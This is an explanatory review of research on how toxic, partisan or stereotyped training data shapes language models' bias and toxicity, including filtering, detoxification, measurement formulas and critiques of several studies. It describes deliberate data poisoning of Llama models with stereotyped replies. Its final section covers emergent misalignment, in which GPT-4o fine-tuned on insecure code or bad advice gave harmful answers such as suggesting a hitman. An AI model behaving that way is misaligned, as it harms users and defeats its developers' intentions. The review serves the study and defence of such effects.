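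In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts. When asked which group fits a description, the models refused more often if the description was negative. They refused 13.6% of negative prompts about race and 3.4% of positive ones, compared with 8.7% and 1.0% for caste. A model might therefore decline to link a low caste with "polluted" but still link a high caste with "pure".

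Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training hides stereotypes in obvious tests but leaves them in less obvious ones. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotype in every direct decision it answered but in only 57% of sentence completions, which is the opposite of the pattern they describe. The refusal rates are stronger evidence, but the study did not include versions of these models from before safety training, so it cannot show what that training changed.

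### Rewriting, labelling or discounting toxic text

A developer can also keep toxic documents but change how the model learns from them. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages. The rewritten pairs scored lower for toxicity than conversations the same model invented. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites only the toxic passages. It reduced GPT2-XL's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18.

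Rewriting may do less for fairness. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using a large language model to rewrite the toxic sentences in the training corpus reduced stereotypes only slightly, much less than deleting those sentences did. The researchers suspect that the rewriting introduced the larger model's own style and biases. If a biased classifier selects the sentences, the rewriter may also turn harmless AAE into standard English, a tendency that *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) addresses.

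Labelling training text for toxicity leaves its wording unchanged. Li and colleagues tested a method that attaches a toxicity score to each training sentence, so that the operator can later ask the model for text with a score of 0. It reduced toxicity on ToxiGen prompts from 41.4 to 22.0. Harmless sentences with the word "gay" would remain in the corpus, but if the classifier gives them high scores, the model would tend to avoid the word when asked for harmless text.

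*IF-GUIDE* (2025) presents a way to find the tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppress their influence during training. The method reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with an uncorrected model and up to threefold compared with methods such as DPO. A developer would need to check whether those tokens include identity terms.

### What a developer would have to measure

Choosing between filtering and later correction takes at least five small models. Two are trained on filtered text and two on unfiltered text, and the planned correction is applied to one model in each pair. The fifth is trained on a corpus cut at random to the size of the filtered one, to separate the effect of losing toxic text from that of losing data. None of the studies above includes all five. Each version needs several training runs, and the corrections should be set to strengths that reduce general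 performance by similar amounts. The models in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* take about 30 GPU-hours to train instead of 500, but they resemble BERT, so they are better for testing stereotypes than what a chatbot writes.

For each group, the developer should first measure how much more a method harms the model's handling of harmless text by or about that group than of comparison text:

Uneven damage(g) = (loss after − loss before on text of group g) − (loss after − loss before on comparison text)

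"Before" means the unfiltered model without correction. A positive result is a warning, but a result near zero doesn't prove that the model is fair, as the output-filter example shows. The developer also has to prompt each model with neutral openings, count how often it mentions each group, and have people judge whether those mentions are friendly, neutral or hostile. The developer should also use prompts in AAE to test whether the answers stay on topic and are as useful as answers to the same questions in standard English.

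People should rate toxicity alongside any classifier, since the classifier may share the bias of the filter or the detoxification method. This takes more ratings than most studies collect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 4% and 2% requires about 1,100 rated outputs per model and group. If the model will also moderate content, the developer needs its false positive and false negative rates for each group, because a model that detects toxicity better on average could still flag more harmless text containing words like "gay" or "Muslim".

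The choice also depends on who will control the model. A company that runs it on its own servers can apply steering or an output filter to every answer. If the company releases the weights, users can leave out these safeguards, and the uncorrected 4chan model was more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone. Further fine-tuning can also bring toxicity back. But filtering the training data may not offer lasting protection either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, even under tampering, but filtering did not seem to prevent toxicity as durably.

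A developer who cannot run these tests should probably filter lightly, using the high cut-off recommended earlier, and then detoxify the model with a method tested on AAE and identity terms. The evidence doesn't yet justify adding 4chan posts to the training data of a general-use model, because the effect on the groups those posts attack is unknown.

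## Fine-tuning on hostile text and measuring what changes

Few developers can afford to pretrain several models and compare them, but many can fine-tune one, and some do so on hostile text. A company may train a chatbot on its own comment section, a researcher may imitate a forum to study it, and an attacker may try to plant a prejudice in a model. Since the original model still exists, anyone with access to both versions can measure what the new text changed.

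The best-known example of fine-tuning on hostile text produced little evidence of what the training changed. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model, later known as GPT-4chan, on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that ten bots running the model posted 30,000 messages on the board over two days, about 10% of all posts there in that time. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, restricted access after more than 1,000 downloads. When one critic prompted the model with a harmless tweet, it replied with the n-word. This shows that the model could be abusive, but not how often, or whether fine-tuning had made it more hostile to some groups than to others.

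### A before-and-after test

The tester first collects outputs from the original model as a baseline, then fine-tunes a copy. Both models continue the same prompts, which differ only in the identity term, such as "My neighbour is Muslim and" and "My neighbour is Christian and". The tester measures the level of toxicity and the gap between groups for each model, then calculates:

Change in gap = gap after fine-tuning − gap before fine-tuning

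Suppose the original model insults Muslims in 2% of its texts and Christians in 1%, and the fine-tuned model insults them in 12% and 11%. The average rate has risen from 1.5% to 11.5%, but the gap between the groups is still one percentage point, and the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.1. The tester should publish the figures for each group so that readers can calculate the measure they need.

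Ready-made prompt sets vary in how closely their prompts about different groups match each other. *DART* (2026) uses two common sets, BOLD and HolisticBias. BOLD covers gender, race, religion, political ideology and profession. Its prompts come from Wikipedia, so prompts about two groups may also differ in subject. HolisticBias inserts descriptions from 13 categories, including disability and age, into templates, which makes it closer to an identity swap.

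A change in gap combines four averages, two from each model, so the earlier rule for comparing two versions of a classifier needs twice the sample:

n ≈ 32 × (s ÷ d)²

Here n is the number of texts per group from each model, and s and d refer to the scores of those texts. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, with s at 0.5, detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 800 texts per group. That figure accounts only for randomness in sampling the texts. Fairness also varies between training runs, as Baldini and colleagues found for classifiers, so one fine-tuned copy is not enough for a firm conclusion.

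### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. For most of the models, the "We are" sentences were more favourable than the "They are" sentences. Human-written sentences in four pretraining corpora showed the same pattern, so a model can learn it from ordinary web text.

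To see how much the training data mattered, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The researchers report that "They are" sentences were 82% more likely to be negative than "We are" sentences before fine-tuning, and 550% more likely afterwards.

These percentages are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. Odds are the probability that an outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the table, the "before" shares come from the published sentence counts, and the "after" shares are estimates from the published regression.

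| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "We are" sentences that are negative | 11% | about 21% |
| "They are" sentences that are negative | 19% | about 63% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 1.7 | about 3 |
| Odds ratio | 1.83 | 6.50 |

After fine-tuning, a "They are" sentence was therefore about three times as likely to be negative as a "We are" sentence, not six and a half times. The change is still large, and both the level of negativity and the gap between the two kinds of sentence rose.

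Hu and colleagues measure "ingroup solidarity" with an odds ratio that compares how often "We are" and "They are" sentences are positive. This ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61. Their regression implies that it rose mainly because the odds of a positive "They are" sentence fell by 59%, while those of a positive "We are" sentence hardly changed.

None of the four sizes of BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, showed significant hostility to "they" before fine-tuning, but all four became much more hostile afterward. Their earlier instruction tuning did not prevent this, though it was meant to teach them tasks, not to make them safe.

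### Removing hostile and self-praising sentences

Hu and colleagues then tested which tweets caused the change. They split the tweets into sentences, picked out those with words such as "we" or "they", and scored them with VADER, a rule-based tool that rates sentiment from −1 to 1. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 seven times, once on all the data and six times on data that kept either half or none of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both.

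Keeping half of these sentences made little difference. Removing all the hostile "they" sentences, or all the self-praising "we" sentences, reduced both biases further. The biases fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below only when both kinds were removed, and the preference for "we" in positive sentences then nearly disappeared.

A toxicity filter would catch some of the hostile sentences but none of the praise. "We are the only party that cares about families" contains no insult, yet it helps teach the model that "we" are good and, by implication, that others are not. The filtering and the main evaluation used different sentiment tools, so the model did not pass simply because the same tool chose its training data and judged its output. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* similarly found that deleting toxic sentences before pretraining reduced bias. However, the detailed test used one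 model with 124 million parameters, which is a narrow basis for Hu and colleagues' wider suggestion that showing people fewer such posts could reduce political polarisation.

The whole experiment also concerns the pronoun "they", which is not a protected group. After training on Republican tweets, "they" often means Democrats, as in one output that calls them evil, but in other sentences it may mean a company or a football team. Negative sentiment is not necessarily hostility, since the classifier gave a negative label to a "We are" sentence apologising for an inconvenience.

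Hu and colleagues tried prompts such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are" on the smallest GPT-2, and found similar preferences for "we". But they ran this test before the partisan fine-tuning, and compared "we" with "they" within each group, not women with men. A model that described each group equally warmly in the first and third person would show no preference for "we" on this test, even if it described Muslims less warmly than Christians.

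### Six forums and one base model

Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, compared the texts that models generate about 15 groups. They fine-tuned six copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on between 1.5 and 2.8 million post-reply pairs from one online community or topic. They then prompted these six models and the original with sentences such as "What do you think about XYZ?", replacing XYZ with words for each group, and collected 13,300 texts from each model. They scored sentiment with VADER and toxicity with Detoxify.

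The table gives average toxicity across all 15 groups, and average sentiment for two of them.

| Fine-tuning data | Toxicity, all groups | Sentiment, Christians | Sentiment, Muslims | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-Neo) | 0.06 | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| ChristianChat, a Christian forum | 0.06 | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Ummah, a Muslim forum | 0.08 | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
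| Reddit posts about COVID-19 | 0.14 | 0.012 | −0.013 | 0.025 |
| Cryptocurrency forums on Reddit | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| NoNewNormal, against pandemic measures | 0.20 | 0.119 | −0.018 | 0.137 |
| WallStreetBets, a share-trading forum | 0.40 | −0.059 | −0.066 | 0.007 |

The ChristianChat model was no more toxic than the original, so a toxicity test alone would have missed that the sentiment gap between Christians and Muslims nearly doubled, from 0.130 (0.300 − 0.170) to 0.236 (0.316 − 0.080). Most of the increase came from texts about Muslims, where sentiment fell by 0.090, while sentiment about Christians rose by only 0.016.

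Fine-tuning on WallStreetBets had the opposite effect. Toxicity rose almost sevenfold, and nearly every text was abusive or concerned banning a user from Reddit. The gap fell to −0.059 − (−0.066) = 0.007 because sentiment about both groups dropped, and it dropped further for Christians than for Muslims.

Toxicity and inequality therefore do not always change together, though WallStreetBets is a less clear example than this pair of groups suggests. Its sentiment score for Jewish people was 0.078, which is 0.144 above its score for Muslims, compared with a gap of only 0.066 in the original model. The largest gap among the three religions was thus slightly wider after fine-tuning on WallStreetBets (0.144) than before it (0.130). A tester who can choose which two groups to compare can make the same model look fair or unfair, so testers should fix the pairs in advance or report all of them.

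Chance may also account for some of the differences. Wald and Pfahler used about 90 words for their 15 groups, but only two for Christians, three for Muslims and four for Jewish people. Each model therefore probably wrote about 300 texts about Christians and 450 about Muslims. If the standard deviation was 0.5, a change in the gap between these two groups has a standard error of about 0.05. The increase of 0.106 after ChristianChat and the fall of 0.123 after WallStreetBets are each roughly twice that. Both changes are probably real, but with only one model per forum, an unusual training run could also explain them.

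The words used for each group were not perfectly comparable either. The words for white people included "American" and "European", while those for bisexual people included "bi", which has other meanings. Wald and Pfahler noticed that nouns and adjectives for the same group produced different sentiment, possibly because nouns strengthen stereotypes. Comparing "a Jew" with "a Christian person" would therefore mix the effect of using a noun with the effect of religion.

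They present the method as a way to study communities, but a model can keep biases it had before fine-tuning. The original GPT-Neo already wrote less positively about Muslims than about Christians, so only the change from that baseline can be evidence about a forum. For example, the Ummah model's small gap between the two groups came mainly from a fall of 0.126 in sentiment about Christians. Without the baseline, that small gap would make the forum appear even-handed.

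### A small share of stereotyped replies

Fine-tuning can change how a model treats a dialect as well as how it treats a named group. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, studied data poisoning, the deliberate addition of harmful examples to training data. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on ordinary instructions mixed with a small share of replies that stereotyped Black people. They then gave the models prompts in African American English (AAE) and the same prompts translated into standard English, and scored the answers with Detoxify, apparently as percentages.

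| Share of stereotyped replies | 1B model, AAE | 1B model, standard | 3B model, AAE | 3B model, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.33% (larger dataset) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.66% (larger dataset) | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.31% (larger dataset) | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

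Where toxicity rose sharply, it rose mainly for AAE prompts. Abbas and colleagues describe standard English as largely unaffected, but the smaller model's score for standard English rose from 0.3 to 11.5 at a share of 5%. That increase is smaller than the one for AAE in percentage points, but about the same in proportion.

They also conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the table does not support this. The larger Llama had the higher score for AAE in three of the six poisoned versions and the lower score in the other three. It scored 5.3 before poisoning and below that in four of the six poisoned versions, while the smaller model's score rose in all six. The smaller model also had the highest score in the table, 66.1, in a version where the larger one scored 2.4.

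The results for two models from other developers are inconclusive. The smallest share affected the seven-billion-parameter Mistral more than either Llama, and Mistral's score for AAE rose steadily with the share in both datasets. At 5%, however, it reached only 14.5, less than either Llama. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen barely changed until the highest share in the larger dataset, when its score jumped to 24.1, but it sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its measured toxicity. These models also differ in much more than size. Abbas and colleagues cite other research in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden harmful behaviour more readily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The claim about size may be right, but their own results are too erratic to confirm it.

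Such jumps suggest that training runs varied a lot or that a few extreme answers dominated the averages. Repeating each version several times would help to tell which. Recording the dialect of the answers would also help, because if a fine-tuned model started to reply in AAE, Detoxify might score its replies as more toxic because of the dialect alone.

The poisoned models also began to answer requests that the originals had refused, and used slurs that were not in the added data. Some of the rise in toxicity may therefore come from weaker safeguards rather than learned stereotypes. Fine-tuning can raise toxicity even without toxic text. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), GPT-4o reached an average Perspective score of 0.24 after fine-tuning on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions.

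### Tests on models of up to eight billion parameters

In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test of how the amount of harmful data matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on seven mixtures of 8,356 examples each, with the harmful share ranging from 0% to 100%, so only the composition varied. They trained three copies of the model on each mixture and compared them with the original.

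| Harmful part of the mixture | Change in agreement with stereotypes | Change in share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 10% | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| 30% | +0.64 | +0.31 |
| 50% | +0.69 | +0.35 |
| 100% | +0.68 | +0.50 |

The first 10% produced about 70% of the total rise in agreement with stereotypes and about 60% of the rise in harmful answers. A developer who finds that a tenth of a dataset is harmful therefore can't assume the effect will be a tenth as large. The experiment included no mixtures between 0% and 10%, so it doesn't show where in that range the rise begins.

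Jeliński and colleagues also made intermediate models using less compute, by averaging the weights of a model fine-tuned on harmless data and one fine-tuned on harmful data in different proportions. Agreement with stereotypes rose gradually with the harmful model's share, increasing by only 0.18 at a 10% share. Averaging two models is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of training on mixed data.

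The models became more willing to agree with stereotypes about nearly every group. Across the Llama models, which of the 24 groups a question was about explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in agreement. Part of the rise may have come from the models refusing less often, which Jeliński and colleagues did not measure separately.

The method's main purpose is to detect such changes without generating text. It compares the model's internal representations of neutral sentences about a group with those of positive and negative sentences, before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves neutral sentences such as "Women attend community events" closer to the negative ones, this counts as increased bias. The method takes about three minutes per model, and its results correlated with output tests in 15 of 18 settings.

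For the separately trained Llama models, it perfectly distinguished those with a large rise in agreement with stereotypes from the rest (AUC 1.00), but it was much less reliable for toxic output on ToxiGen prompts (AUC 0.65). It also cannot identify which groups a model has begun to treat worse. It is therefore useful for deciding which fine-tuned models to test fully, but not for measuring the gap.

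The "we" and "they" pattern also appears in newer models than the ones Hu and colleagues fine-tuned. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal connections responsible for it in two GPT-2 models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. A small set of connections, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the effect. The set changed after fine-tuning, whether the new data was meant to reduce the bias or consisted of Shakespeare's works, so a developer would have to locate the bias again after each round. Disrupting these connections reduced the bias more than disrupting random ones did, but it also substantially damaged performance on tests of grammar, common sense and word prediction.

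Eight billion parameters is small by current standards. Jeliński and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their findings hold for larger models or for ordinary fine-tuning data, rather than data chosen to be harmful.

### Stereotypes that toxicity scores miss

The original GPT-Neo wrote that asexual people may have a physical or mental flaw that keeps them from earning money. Detoxify gave this a toxicity score of only 0.25. The sentence contains no insult or swear word, and classifiers trained on comments that raters found rude mainly learn to recognize rudeness.

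Sentiment scores have the opposite weakness. One text from the WallStreetBets model insulted women's intelligence and got a toxicity score of 0.83, but its sentiment score was a clearly positive 0.65, probably because it ended with an offer of help. The two tools together catch more than either alone, but a politely worded stereotype with a cheerful ending could pass both.

Models built as guardrails have a similar blind spot. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 46,781 English texts from 12 datasets and tested whether detectors could identify bias against a group and the grounds for it, such as race or religion. The table gives F1 scores for three of the detectors: the guardrail Llama Guard 3, a general Llama model with ten examples in its prompt, and DeBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned on part of the same collection.

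| Dataset | Kind of text | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate and toxicity | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| ToxiGen | Hate and toxicity | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 50 | 95 | 97 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0 | 92 | 100 |

Llama Guard did as well as the others on open hate but poorly on stereotypes, and it flagged none of the biased sentences about gender and occupation. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a forum full of stereotypes and tests it with this guardrail, a low score is weak evidence of what the model learned.

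The result is zero partly because a guardrail is supposed to stop harmful requests and answers, and a single sentence about a woman with a traditionally female job harms nobody. Bias appears when a model writes such sentences repeatedly and rarely gives women other jobs. A tool that scores one text at a time can't detect this, so a tester has to count how often each group appears with particular jobs, crimes or illnesses, and compare the counts. Wald and Pfahler found such a pattern by reading their outputs, in which texts about transgender and asexual people mentioned mental illness or impairment much more often than texts about other groups.

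Replacing the guardrail with a general language model only partly solves the problem. Over the whole benchmark, Llama Guard without examples missed 44% of the biased texts and wrongly flagged 18% of the unbiased ones. Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples missed only 5% but wrongly flagged 56%. Its score of 95 on CrowS-Pairs is less impressive than it looks, because Majumdar and colleagues included only biased sentences from that dataset, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100. DeBERTa had the best balance, missing 5% and wrongly flagging 23%, but it had the advantage of training on texts from the same sources.

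This matters for the second test by Abbas and colleagues, in which GPT-4o judged whether answers to AAE prompts contained any of ten stereotypes about Black people. It found stereotypes in many answers with low toxicity scores, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that poisoning spreads prejudice that Detoxify misses. For Qwen, it found stereotypes in 34% of answers when 0.1% of the data was poisoned and in 38% at the highest share in the larger dataset. At the shares in between, the figure ranged from 32% to 42%.

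If the rate of stereotyped answers hardly changes with the amount of poisoned data, the models may have had a similar rate before poisoning, or the judge may be causing it. The published results for Qwen and Mistral include no figure for the unpoisoned models, which would have settled the question. The judge, GPT-4o, also saw the AAE prompt next to each answer and had a list of stereotypes to choose from, and both could have encouraged it to find a stereotype. A fairer procedure would hide the prompt and mix in answers from the original model and answers to standard English prompts, without telling the judge the source of each answer.

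### A scorer that reacts to "gay"

A toxicity classifier can also score harmless text as hostile. Wald and Pfahler report that their classifiers treat the word "gay" as severely toxic. Texts about gay people had the highest average toxicity of all 15 groups in all seven of their models, including the original GPT-Neo. The difference from texts about straight people stayed between 0.02 and 0.07, even though average toxicity ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. One would expect such a steady difference if the classifiers reacted more to the word than to anything the models had learned from the forums.

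The results for economic class have a similar problem. The original model's largest sentiment gap was between rich people (0.427) and poor people (0.007). But VADER rates the word "rich" as positive and "poor" as negative, and models tend to repeat words from the prompt. The toxicity scores for the two groups differed by only 0.05.

It may seem that comparing the models before and after fine-tuning solves this, because the same scorer judges both and its errors should cancel out. They cancel only in part. If h(g) is the true share of hostile texts about group g, the scorer will flag:

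flagged share(g) = h(g) × (1 − FNR(g)) + (1 − h(g)) × FPR(g)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the true share of hostile texts from 2% to 10%, both among texts about gay people and among texts about straight people. The scorer misses 20% of hostile texts about either group. It wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts about straight people and 30% of those about gay people.

| Texts about | Truly hostile, before and after | Flagged before | Flagged after | Flagged after, if the model uses "gay" less |
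|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight people | 2%, 10% | 3.6% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Gay people | 2%, 10% | 31.0% | 35.0% | 21.5% |
| Gap | 0, 0 | 27.4 points | 25.2 points | 11.7 points |

The scores show a large gap before fine-tuning, when there is none, and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The results in the last column are more misleading. The fine-tuned model still writes about gay people when prompted but uses the word "gay" less often in harmless texts, so the false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%. As a result, the share of texts about gay people that are flagged drops by almost a third, although hostility towards them has increased fivefold.

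Something similar may have happened with ChristianChat. Average toxicity for texts about gay people fell from 0.155 to 0.141 after fine-tuning, which looks like a small improvement. But average sentiment also fell, from 0.221 to 0.129, which suggests the texts became less friendly. Forum members expressing disapproval of homosexuality in polite religious language could explain both changes.

If people label a sample of the outputs, the tester can correct the flagged share by rearranging the formula:

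h(g) = (flagged share(g) − FPR(g)) ÷ (1 − FPR(g) − FNR(g))

For texts about gay people after fine-tuning, this gives (0.35 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10, the true share. The error rates have to come from labelled outputs of the same model, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes. Applying the false positive rate from before fine-tuning to the 21.5% in the last column would give a negative share of hostile texts, a clear sign that the rate no longer applies.

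The correction also becomes unreliable when true hostility is rare and false positives are common. If the measured false positive rate were 27% instead of 30%, the estimate would rise from 10% to 15%. With 200 labelled harmless texts per group, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about six points, larger than most differences a tester wants to measure. It is then simpler to have people rate a larger sample without knowing which model wrote each text, and to use the automatic scores only to choose which further texts to read.

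## Telling the effect of toxic data from the effect of fine-tuning itself

Models became more hostile after Hu and colleagues fine-tuned them on partisan tweets, and after Abbas and colleagues mixed stereotyped replies into their training data. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot show how much of the change comes from the toxic text, because fine-tuning on any text can weaken the safety training that taught a model to avoid harmful output. To attribute the change to the toxic text, a tester has to know what the same amount of training on harmless text would have done.

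### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each model then responded to 2,400 prompts, and a hate speech classifier scored the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored above 0.5. Microsoft has not released the pretrained versions of its Phi models.

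| Model (Hawkins and colleagues) | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Gemma-2B's rate of toxic output rose from 1.1% to 8.8% after fine-tuning. If the training data had come from a hateful forum, the forum would have seemed the obvious cause. Llama-2's rate barely changed. The overall rates are higher than in ordinary use because 1,000 of the prompts were chosen for their severe toxicity. On 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, Gemma-2B's rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7%.

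Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes and a way to distinguish them. If the models forget their safety training, each model's toxicity rate should move back towards that of its pretrained version. If they learn from Dolly, their rates should converge. The paper's table fits the second prediction better. The six models' rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before fine-tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. Among the four models with a known pretrained rate, Llama-2 had the highest pretrained rate and the lowest rate after Dolly, while Gemma-2B showed the reverse. Forgetting alone cannot explain why Gemma-2B became more toxic than its pretrained version.

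This is weak evidence, since they fine-tuned each model only once. Five of the six fine-tuned models also have names that indicate 4-bit compression. If the original models ran uncompressed, compression could explain some of the difference.

Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always make a model less safe. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with seven to eight billion parameters on cleaned-up conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train few parameters, with three runs per setting. Across the 235 fine-tuned models that still worked properly, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA tended to improve safety slightly. Of the four original models, only Gemma-7B became significantly less safe on average.

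Taraghi and colleagues also measured fairness with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. Improvements in safety did not reliably improve fairness. A developer therefore needs a control, the same model fine-tuned with the same method on harmless data, and has to measure its bias separately from its safety.

### What 100 prompts can show

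Hawkins and colleagues included 100 prompts each on race, gender, age and religion. For small samples like these, chance alone can produce large differences. If the toxic share changes from p₁ to p₂, with *n* prompts each time, then:

standard error of the change = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Gemma-2B's toxic share rose from 1% to 8% on the race prompts. The standard error of this rise is √[(0.0099 + 0.0736) ÷ 100], or 2.9 points, so the margin of error is about 5.7 points and the seven-point rise is probably real. On the age prompts, the share rose from 1% to 5%. That four-point rise could be chance, because the margin of error is 4.7 points.

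Gemma-2B's rise after fine-tuning on Dolly was seven points on race and four on age. The three-point difference has a margin of error of 7.4 points, because it combines the errors of four percentages, so it doesn't show that Dolly made the model worse on race than on age.

The other models' results are no clearer. Of the 24 changes in the table (six models and four topics), only seven are statistically significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test. The largest difference between two topics is in Llama-3.1, where the toxic share rose by six points on gender and fell by three on religion. Even this nine-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points. Detecting a three-point difference at toxicity rates of around 5% requires about 1,700 prompts per topic, by the rule given earlier for a change in gap.

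More prompts would still not reveal bias between groups if the tester reported only one figure for all religions.

### Harm that spreads from narrow data

Some harmful training data contains no toxic language. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The original model gave no harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions, but the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 20% of them, for example suggesting that a user hire a hitman to kill her husband. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that is harmful or against the developer's intentions.

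The study's controls separate the influence of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning itself. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. The effect therefore seems to depend on the intention that the training examples imply. However, the study measured general harm. Only one of its eight main questions concerned gender roles, and none compared how the models treated two groups.

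Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They looked for what had changed inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. It became more active in every model with emergent misalignment. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. The passages that activate it include sexist and racist jokes, but Wang and colleagues tested only for general harm.

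Their result may not carry over to toxicity datasets, because those mostly contain text by people and the bad advice came from a language model. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code, mathematics and answers to questions, its misalignment score rose whether the material was good or bad, but the "toxic persona" feature hardly activated. The harmful answers appeared along with garbled ones, and almost disappeared when the researchers counted only models that still wrote coherently. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the training text made both kinds of answer less common. Dolly is also human-written, so a similar effect may have contributed to the rise that Hawkins and colleagues found, but they did not measure coherence.

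It is unclear how much bad data a model can tolerate. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, although the "toxic persona" feature became more active at 5%. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested GPT-4o with 10% to 90% bad data in four subjects, with three runs of each mixture. They contradict themselves about the smaller amounts. In the results section, they call the effect of 10% to 25% bad data on moral alignment insignificant, but in the discussion they report a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers.

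Even a clear threshold for general harm would not guarantee fairness. In the experiment by Jeliński and colleagues, described in the previous section, 10% harmful data produced most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, came closer to measuring bias. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on about 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex is acceptable, such as selecting animals for breeding. They then asked the models about people, where choosing by sex would be discrimination. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. A filter for toxic or harmful text would not have removed the training examples. The models also gave misaligned answers to at most 1.8% of the usual emergent-misalignment questions, so a test of general harm would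 have missed the problem.

These figures measure how often the models discriminated by sex, but not whether they disadvantaged women or men. They are also probably higher than a typical developer would see, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training and test questions in pairs with a similar structure.

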